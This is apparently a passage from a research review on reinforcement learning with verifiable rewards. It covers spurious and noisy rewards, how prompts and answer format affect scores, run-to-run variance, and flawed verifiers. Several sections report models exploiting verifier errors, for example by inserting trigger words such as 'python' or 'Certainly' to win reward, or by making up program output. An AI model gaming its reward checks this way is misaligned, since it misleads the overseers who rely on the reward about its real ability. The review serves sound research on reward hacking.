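Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a standardized evaluation with sampling settings tuned for each model and a suitable prompt. The untrained model scored 64.3%, which is between the other starting scores. The table subtracts each starting score from the final scores that Shao and colleagues reported.

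| Reward | Final score | Gain over 49.4% (default prompt) | Over 64.3% (standardized) | Over 68.8% (spurious prompt) | Over 72.2% (no template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

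With the standardized starting score, the gain from random rewards shrinks by about 70% and the gain from format rewards disappears. The ground-truth reward keeps about half of its gain. It beats random rewards by 7.7 points in every column, but that lead is now more than half of its gain.

These subtractions could understate the gains, because the final scores come from the default prompt and a better prompt might also help the trained models. But it can't help them as much as it helps the untrained model. Dropping the template added about 22 points before training, and the same increase would take the ground-truth model from 78.5% to roughly 100%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model scored only 82.9% in the standardized evaluation.

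Testing both models in the same way avoids the problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three published models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. These scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model. This is close to the 14.2-point gain in the table for ground-truth rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test models trained on random rewards, so the size of the gain from random rewards under equal conditions remains uncertain.

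The prompt also doesn't explain why training with random rewards raised the model's score. It explains why the starting score was low and had so much room to rise, but random rewards don't favor responses that work well with the template.

### Answers the scoring program misses

Prompts can also affect scores by changing where the model puts its answer. The prompts in *DAPO*'s training data include an instruction to end with a line that begins "Answer:", but Qwen models usually put the final answer in a box. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe and found that the unfamiliar format hindered the model. Its reasoning was noticeably more stable when the training prompt specified a boxed answer.

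Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), measured how answer format affects the scores of four Qwen3 models. They asked for the answer either in a box or on an "Answer:" line, and looked for it in the format they had requested. On MATH-500, the smallest model scored 81.0% with the box and 39.1% with the "Answer:" line. When they gave no format instruction and looked for a box, scores were within about 2 points of those with the box instruction.

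They also counted responses that gave the correct answer in a box, which the program had missed because it looked for an "Answer:" line. The table combines their results on MATH-500 and two years of AIME, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Box | "Answer:" line | Difference (points) | Correct but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7% | 35.6% | 39.1 | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 55.2% | 19.2 | 9.5% |
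| Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 48.5% | 28.6 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 48.4% | 27.7 | 2.7% |

Missed boxes explain about half the drop for the two smaller models but only 10% to 14% for the larger ones. Sang and colleagues conclude that the instruction also made the reasoning worse. Some of the remaining drop could come from the scoring, because the "Answer:" program required an exact match while the other accepted equivalent expressions. This difference should matter less on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, yet scores fell sharply there too. The largest model went from 20.8% to 5.6% on AIME 2025.

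The effect of answer format depends on the model and the benchmark. *R$^3$L* (2026) reports that putting answers in tags instead of a box lowered two Qwen2.5 models' GSM8K scores by about 7 points but changed most other scores by no more than 2. A small Llama model did about equally well with both formats. If Llama models have little to gain from learning a format, this could be one reason spurious rewards helped ordinary Llama models less.

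*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from the position of the answer. Lyu generated responses from published models trained with RLVR and from their untrained versions, then scored the same responses twice, first with programs in public code and then with a more flexible program that also accepts an answer stated in the text. Several of the public programs look for a boxed answer first. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, Lyu pooled the comparisons in which the public program showed a clear gain and the flexible one could find answers at similar rates in both models' responses. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the flexible one, so 82% of it came from format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the same responses. Pooling every comparison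 with a nonzero reported gain, instead of only the selected ones, gives 75% rather than 82%.

The result doesn't apply everywhere. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format share was also close to zero for programs that read only the box, because both the trained and untrained models had boxed at least 96% of the answers that the flexible program could find.

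Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably scores so low on MATH-500 before training because the chat template leads it to write worse solutions or give no clear answer. The scoring program probably isn't missing many correct answers. Training that corrects the template's effect does improve the model's responses, but a different prompt can correct much of it too.

### Repeated tests of the same model

Scores also vary when the model stays the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the responses. Scores for a single model differed by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC. Oertell and colleagues found a separate kind of variation, which came from retraining the model with a new seed.

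Sampling settings and hardware added more variation. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks. When they retested models that other groups had trained from a small distilled DeepSeek model, most of the reported gains were no longer significant.

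Noise of this kind is too small to explain the results on MATH-500, where the standard deviation across repeated evaluations of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was only 0.5 points. It was 3.8 points on AIME 2024 and 3.9 on AIME 2025.

It matters more for the comparison between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which is part of the case for contamination. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards helped much more on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 2.0, 10.0 and 7.3 points on the 2024 problems and 2.0, −0.9 and 0.1 on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests.

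The 2025 problems were also harder for the untrained model, which scored 8.7% on them and 20.7% on the 2024 set. The model with the 10-point gain had improved its 2024 score by about half, and the same relative improvement in 2025 would have added only 4 points. Averaging ten evaluations reduces the standard error of each score to a little over 1 point, so a 4-point gain would probably have been visible. But each year has only 30 problems. The 2025 set may have happened to contain fewer problems that training helps with, and repeating the evaluation can't rule that out.

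## Explanations from the starting model

Since better prompts raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score without training, the untrained model can already do much of what training appears to add. Several researchers therefore propose that training with spurious rewards increases the frequency of a useful behavior that the model already shows some of the time. This would explain why the same reward helps one model and not another. Random rewards don't favor the behavior, so the explanation also needs a reason for it to become more frequent. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, but Chen and colleagues consider clipping too weak to explain the increase.

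### Python without an interpreter

The best-documented habit is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a mathematics question by writing a Python program, predicting its output without running it, and then stating an answer. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote code, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and concluded that the distance is $3\sqrt{13}$. The answer is right, and the predicted output is correct to 14 decimal places.

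Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python, and 60.9% of those were correct. For responses without code, the 2025 version of the paper gives two accuracies, 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only the lower one fits the model's overall score of 49.4%, because

$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 = 49.4,$$

whereas 35.0% would give 51.8. The table probably repeats the share of responses without code, which is also 35.0%. The abstract of the 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues doesn't mention either accuracy, but it keeps the finding that spurious rewards raise code frequency from 65% to over 90%.

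| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when told to use Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models are the only ones that are more accurate when they write code, and they are also the two that clearly gained from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data for these models contained many solutions with code. Changing the numbers in a benchmark question did not lower Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, but retelling the question as a different story made the model stop writing code.

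The 33-point accuracy gap between responses with and without code may exist because the model writes code for the kinds of question it handles well, rather than because code makes it more accurate.

### Questions that switched to code

With every reward except the random one, code frequency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards it later fell again, as the model got better at solving problems in words.

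Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers to each MATH-500 question before training and after 150 steps, and noted whether each answer used code. Before training, the model answered 247 of the 500 questions correctly. The table is derived from their counts.

| Reward | Responses with code after 150 steps | Additional correct answers | Share from questions that switched to code | Share from questions answered in words both times |
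|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47% | 144 | 25% | 43% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 135 | 50% | 21% |
| Incorrect label | 86% | 121 | 59% | 15% |
| Format | 93% | 110 | 75% | 7% |
| Random | 82% | 78 | 82% | 21% |

With random rewards, most of the improvement came from the 142 questions on which the model switched from words to code. Accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On the 268 questions that the model answered with code both times, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, so the two shares in the last row add up to more than 100%. With ground-truth rewards, the largest part of the gain came from questions that the model answered in words both times.

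However, switching to code can't explain the whole gain if the model's accuracy with code stayed at 60.9%. Using code on every question would then have raised its score by 11.5 points, but the full random-reward run raised it by 21.4. Either the questions on which the model switched to code suited code unusually well, or its responses also improved in some other way.

### Adding and removing code

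Shao and colleagues tested whether code itself raises accuracy by making models start every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, close to the 65.0% it reached after 150 steps of training with random rewards. As the table of models shows, the same sentence lowered the scores of models that write poor code or none. One exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code unprompted but still improved from 3% to 13%.

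They also trained models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its responses, and both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt. Other models improved little.

These two experiments are good evidence that more code can produce a large gain in this model, but weaker evidence that the gain is specific to code. The "spurious prompt", irrelevant placeholder text, helped the same model more than the instruction to use Python did. Any change that moves the model away from its usual response to the default prompt may help, and the Python instruction makes such a change in addition to increasing the use of code.

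In a third experiment, Shao and colleagues gave the usual rewards only to responses that did not contain "python". The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on AMC and AIME, and ground-truth rewards still helped. Some gains from spurious rewards therefore don't require the model to write more code. Shao and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels may also encourage other useful behavior, such as less repetition.

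The format reward result is harder to interpret because the new rule discourages code instead of holding its frequency constant. If the rule had eliminated code and changed nothing else, accuracy should have fallen toward 28%. A format reward could improve the responses in other ways and still produce no net gain, because the loss of code would cancel the improvement.

Rewarding only responses without code helped models that write bad code. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with ordinary format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the same rewards also required responses to contain no code. The combined rewards provide useful information about how to respond, even though they contain none about the correct answer.

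This kind of test doesn't work for random rewards. A coin flip that rewards only responses without code is no longer random, because it penalizes code. The experiments therefore show that code can raise the score, but not why random rewards make code more frequent. In their summary for ICML, Shao and colleagues argue that making code reasoning more frequent can raise benchmark scores without teaching new reasoning skills, because code reasoning is correlated with better performance in these models.

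### Tasks the model can already do

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for a more general condition: spurious rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whatever method it uses. The paper calls this ability model-task alignment and measures it before training by pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on either mathematics or logic puzzles, using the DAPO variant of GRPO. From the pass@k curves, they judged alignment to be strong for Qwen on mathematics and for both models on the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Operation uses newly defined mathematical operations, and Counterfactual uses made-up premises. They judged alignment to be weak for the other combinations of model and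 task. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for some combinations.

| Model and task | Alignment | Accuracy before | Correct | Random | Incorrect label | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 | +14.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2% | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | +62.4 | +13.6 | −4.4 | +4.4 |
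| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4% | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 | +8.4 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4% | +2.4 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | weak | 1.5% | +41.1 | +8.7 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, BBH reasoning tasks | weak | 45.2% | +17.5 | −12.5 | −14.9 | −0.8 |

The Operation results are the most informative. Neither model ever completed an Operation question word for word when given the first 80% of it, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. Llama used no code on these questions before or after training with spurious rewards, yet all three of those rewards raised its score by 8 to 10 points. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions. With that many questions, one gain of this size is only about twice its standard error, but three similar gains are stronger evidence than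 one.

How often the model writes code also fails to explain Qwen2.5-7B's gains on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that this model was less accurate with code than without it. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards cut its code use from 89.1% to 12.4%, as one would expect if training favored the better method. But random rewards raised code use to 94.2%, and accuracy still rose by 16.7 points. Shao and colleagues saw no clear gain from random rewards in the same model, perhaps because they used ordinary GRPO with different settings.

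Alignment predicts the results only roughly. Llama had little room to improve on Counterfactual, but Qwen had plenty and still lost 4.4 points with incorrect labels. Qwen also gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, where alignment was supposedly weak. BBH fits worst, because random and incorrect rewards both lowered Qwen's score there even though its accuracy before training was higher than on MATH-500 or Operation, which means its pass@k must be at least 45%. Guesses may inflate pass@k on BBH, since many of its questions have only a few possible answers. Wu and colleagues don't correct for guessing or give a cutoff between strong and weak alignment.

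They also report one score per combination, without repeated training runs. With random rewards, a second run could turn out quite differently.

### Training potential behind equal scores

*Probe with Participation Trophies* repeats such runs many times, using versions of OLMo-2-7B from many points in its training. The paper's central concept is reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a fixed set of training rules. For a starting model $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, the definition is

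$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of permitted training procedures, $J$ is the score on the task, and $U$ is the randomness in training. Reachability is the best average score that any permitted procedure can achieve. The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on how much training can improve the score without information about correctness.

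Two versions of OLMo-2 show that a model's accuracy before reinforcement learning is not enough to predict how much it will improve. The versions, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining, each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic word problems. In four training runs per version with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from the earlier version and 55.0% from the later one. The averages were 5.3% and 31.1%, so the difference doesn't depend on one lucky run. With random rewards, both versions averaged 3.0%.

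The scores before training came from each version's most probable response. The later version may have had more correct answers among its less probable responses. If so, pass@k would have distinguished the two versions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

The paper's experiment with shared rollouts tests whether the starting model itself matters. Two later versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from mid-training, were trained on the same rollouts, which came from the mid-training version. The pretraining version gained 2.9 points on average, and the mid-training version gained 13.7. The gap cannot be due to the quality of the rollouts, since both versions used the same ones, or to clipping, since the update had none.

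The gap is uncertain. An interval for the difference in average gains runs from 3.3 to 19.0 points, entirely above zero. But the mid-training version gained more in 11 of the 16 pairs of runs, which could easily happen by chance, and the sign test that the researchers had planned in advance was not significant.

A larger problem is that the scoring program could take the wrong number as the answer. The version from the end of pretraining often followed its answer with a new question of its own, and the program could pick a number from that text. When the researchers ignored everything after the first invented question, this supposedly weaker version's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, far above the other version's, which rose from 13.5% to 14.5%.

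| Version trained on the mid-training rollouts | Full response, before → after | Up to the first invented question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

Under the second rule, the two versions still respond differently to the same training, but random rewards make one much worse and bring the other only to about the level where the first started. This looks more like one model recovering something the other already did than like a more capable model drawing on hidden ability.

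### Three stages

The researchers trained each of 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 on the arithmetic problems four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. They describe three stages in the model's development. A dormant model barely improves with either reward. A receptive model improves a lot with correct rewards but little with random ones. An autodidactic, or self-taught, model can improve with both.

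| Version | Stage | Accuracy before | Average after correct rewards | Average after random rewards | Best run with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | dormant | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion) | receptive | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Mid-training, +5 billion | autodidactic | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| Mid-training, +13 billion | autodidactic | 19.0% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
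| Mid-training, +50 billion | autodidactic | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 23.5% |

These results clearly show the first two stages but not the third, because random rewards lowered the average score in two of the three mid-training versions shown. Across all 12 mid-training versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10.

The stages came at different times for other tasks and models. With correct rewards, an OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on 462 billion tokens reached 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities but was still nearly untrainable on arithmetic. In OLMo-3-7B, random rewards produced large gains only late in mid-training, when they raised the average from 30.0% to 47.7%. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B became receptive but never gained much from random rewards.

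The mid-training data may explain the change between the second and third stages. OLMo-2's mid-training mixture included grade-school word problems, some of them from the training set of GSM8K, and the researchers modeled their own problems on GSM8K. The model had therefore been trained on the same kind of task, though not on the test questions. The learning-rate schedule and the rest of the data changed at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word problems. More mid-training also didn't make random rewards work more reliably, since the version with 5 billion tokens of mid-training gained far more than the version with 50 billion.

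### Training on random tokens

The researchers next changed the training questions but kept the random rewards. They used the last mid-training version, which started at 20.5%, and always tested it on real arithmetic problems with the usual instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning.

| Training input | Runs | Average final accuracy | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
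|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

All the inputs except bare random tokens included the mathematics instruction. Some runs on random tokens reached high accuracy with the instruction, but none did without it. The paper concludes that the instruction gives the model usable information about the task even when there is no problem to solve.

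On average, however, random tokens with the instruction made the model slightly worse. The size of the change, whether up or down, was clearly larger with the instruction, averaging 12.6 points compared with 1.1 without it. The evidence that the instruction made improvement more frequent is weak, since four of 32 runs improved with it and none did without it.

A plainer explanation for the size of the changes is that the test uses the same instruction as the training, so random updates made with that instruction directly affect the responses being tested. Updates made after random tokens alone mostly affect what the model writes after other random tokens. The weights changed by similar amounts in the two conditions, which fits this explanation. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, because the researchers removed digits and words such as "answer" from the set used without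 the instruction.

Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern with a better average. With the instruction, its eight runs ended between 0% and 91.5% and averaged 50.8%, up from about 44% at the start. One Llama-3.1-8B run reached 64.0%, but that model's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

### Average gains and best runs

Much of the evidence for the third stage comes from the best run at each version. Of the 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, 15 ended at 50% or above, while none of the 200 runs in pretraining did. But another 20 mid-training runs passed 50% and then fell back, 56 of the 96 ended below their starting score, and the average gain across all 96 was 3.7 points.

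Some of the successful runs also ignored the requested answer format. Under a strict rule requiring the number on its own marked line, all 15 scored below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The answers were still numerically correct, so these runs did get better at producing the right numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the change could be superficial. For example, the model could have become more reliable at writing out answers it could already find.

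The paper proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Each reward is an independent coin flip, so a different answer key would leave every training run exactly the same. But choosing the run with the highest test accuracy does use the answer key. The paper calculates that a choice among $N$ runs can convey up to $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 3 bits for eight runs and 5 bits for 32.

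Choosing the best of eight runs provides at most three bits of information, but that does not limit how much the choice can raise accuracy. One bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a useless one. In the last mid-training version, random rewards on ordinary problems lowered the average score from 20.5% to 13.8%, but the best of the eight runs scored 23.5%, so selecting it made an average loss look like a gain.

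The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so comparing the best of eight random-reward runs with the best of four correct-reward runs favors the random rewards. Averages avoid both problems. The paper's formal definition of reachability uses averages, but its main graphs plot the best runs.

Averaging doesn't remove all influence of the answer key, because the researchers chose their learning rate and another training setting after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, which they had scored for correctness. The paper's proof covers only the training after that choice.

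A best run still shows that random updates can produce a model with high accuracy. It doesn't show that training alone was enough to find that model, because nobody could have told the 15 successful runs from the other 81 without the answer key.

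## What accurate rewards add

A ground-truth reward is based on the answer key at every step of training. Researchers have tested how much this accuracy matters by making a known share of the rewards wrong.

### Flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and flipped the rewards on a random share of the questions. On a flipped question, every correct rollout earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. The best MATH-500 score during training was 75.85% with no questions flipped and 72.02% with 40% flipped, and training collapsed at 50%.

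Lv and colleagues suggest that the model tolerates so many flips because rollouts with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that 60% of the questions push the model toward correct answers and 40% push it away, so the net push is still in the right direction, at a fifth of the usual strength (the factor $J$ is 0.2). With 50% of the questions flipped, the pushes cancel. If the reasoning in rewarded wrong answers were enough to teach the model, that run should have improved too.

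The low starting score makes the model look more tolerant of flipped rewards than it is. Lv and colleagues measured about 5% before training, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model, so more than half of the rise to 72% may come from the model overcoming an unsuitable prompt. Even measured from 41.6%, the run with 40% of rewards flipped kept 89% of the clean run's gain.

Lv and colleagues also trained the model without checking its answers. A response received 0.025 for each phrase it contained from a list of 40, such as "we know that" and "let me check", minus a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, 5.6 points below the peak with correct rewards. It then fell because the model kept revisiting its earlier steps until it hit the length limit. Lv and colleagues take the peak as direct evidence that the model had learned to reason in pretraining. But they had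 collected the phrases from a model trained with correct rewards, so the choice of phrases depended indirectly on the answer key.

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less noise in the same study. It collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. A model that seldom succeeds gives the accurate rewards few correct rollouts to reinforce, while the flipped rewards keep reinforcing whatever it wrote.

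The effect of flipped rewards also depends on whether the flips hit whole questions or single rollouts. In a study with program tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts are correct, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and no update. Flipping each reward separately with a probability of 10% makes the rewards unequal 57% of the time. If only one is flipped, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 even though its answer is correct.

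### Training on the model's own mistakes

Random flips leave most questions with the right label, but Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the case where every label is a mistake the model itself tends to make. They began with the incorrect-label data that Shao and colleagues had built for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that many labels were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels gave the right answer in another notation. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers and GPT-5 to compare the labels with them. They then removed the questions with correct labels, which were 16.4% of the total, leaving 12,769.

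The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC after training on the remaining labels than after training on correct labels. It did no better than after training with a format reward.

This loss is compatible with the 24.1-point gain that Shao and colleagues reported for incorrect labels, because they compared against the untrained model and Zhu and Kang compared against a model trained on correct labels. Shao and colleagues' incorrect-label run also scored lower than their ground-truth run, by 5.0 points.

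Zhu and Kang's own results suggest that the correct labels in the data explain little of the earlier finding, although they call the finding invalid because of those labels. In their runs, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. At that rate, making 16.4% of the labels correct would recover about 1.5 points. Their setup also differed from the one Shao and colleagues used, with a learning rate ten times as high and one update per batch instead of eight.

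The starting score may matter more. On MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong labels scored about the same as the untrained model on a single attempt, without the large gain that Shao and colleagues found. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, using a prompt that works poorly for this model. A reward for matching any plausible answer can help a model recover from a poor prompt, but measured against a higher starting score, the same recovery would look like no gain.

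The model's average reward during training was 149% higher with these wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. Its responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens after training on the wrong labels, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones.

Arbitrary labels did more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Rollouts rarely match such a label, so most groups give no update. When a single rollout does match, it gets a very large advantage, nearly always for a wrong answer, and any correct rollouts in its group become less likely. The accumulation of these rare updates probably caused the drop in accuracy.

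Human labeling errors also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain questions into database queries, and found that 62% needed correction. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions, and the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected one.

### Lucky guesses and dependable shortcuts

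In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of verifier error on one task, adding and subtracting decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could introduce exactly the errors they wanted and still track true accuracy. They trained two base models for 500 steps with DAPO. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

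| Verifier error in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
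| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo finished the 500 steps up to 13.5 points lower. Errors that a model could trigger did far more damage, and the two trigger words had very different effects.

When the reward is for saying "Certainly", a response can open with the word and then solve the problem normally. Once nearly every response does so, all the rewards in a group are equal, so learning stops and accuracy stays where it is. When the rewarded word was "python", the models learned to write a program and make up its output instead of doing careful arithmetic, so accuracy collapsed. Shao and colleagues had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding "python", because that model's Python responses were usually more accurate than its others.

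Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the rollouts that contain it, and let $A^*$ be the advantage each would have under a perfect verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A trigger has a positive value when responses containing it are better than average. The researchers trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word trigger. Common phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" led OLMo to repeat the prompt endlessly, and its accuracy ended at 2%. Phrases with a positive value tended to stop progress early, and rare phrases with a negative value usually faded out.

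Lucky guesses and dependable shortcuts therefore affect training differently. A model can't get better at blind guessing when the options are well balanced, so sound reasoning can still earn more reward. A dependable shortcut is rewarded every time, and each use makes the model more likely to use it again.

The models exploited the shortcut less when it was rewarded less reliably. When "python" was wrongly rewarded only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and learning was only slightly delayed. This is probably because the models rarely wrote "python" at first, and their accuracy passed 50% before the habit could spread. The difference in success rates alone doesn't explain the result, since a 50% chance of reward was initially higher than the models' accuracy of about 20%. An instruction-tuned Qwen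 model that never wrote "python" learned as if the verifier were perfect.

A verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how much its errors harm training. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, instead of both, halves the range of accepted errors, but it led to worse results, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low. Conversely, a verifier that rejected every English response accepted almost no correct answers at first, but training still worked because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

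Even occasional accurate rewards can undo much of the harm from a faulty verifier. With "Certainly" as the trigger, using the perfect verifier for one step in ten restored most of the learning. With "python", using it for one step in two prevented the collapse, but using it less often only slowed the collapse. The models often kept the trigger and combined it with correct work. When they did, the faulty verifier accepted every answer and gave no update, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier.

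### Weak program tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effect of naturally occurring reward errors. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 programming tasks. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each set included five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

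The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The researchers scored both models on new tasks with the larger test set, and the model trained with the stronger tests was ahead by only 0.20 points (interval −0.42 to 0.74). The accurate reward measured progress during training better but added almost nothing to the model's ability.

Unlike in the "python" experiment, the errors here are specific to particular tasks. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task usually won't pass those for another, so there is no general trick to reinforce. The untrained models already produced the same wrong programs, which suggests that training reinforced existing mistakes rather than creating new exploits. But small models trained for 400 steps may just not have found an exploit. In the train-labeling experiment by Helff and colleagues, the shortcut that worked on every task began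 to spread only after about 250 steps.

### Catching up with more attempts

Correct rewards may raise a model's accuracy without teaching it to solve new questions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

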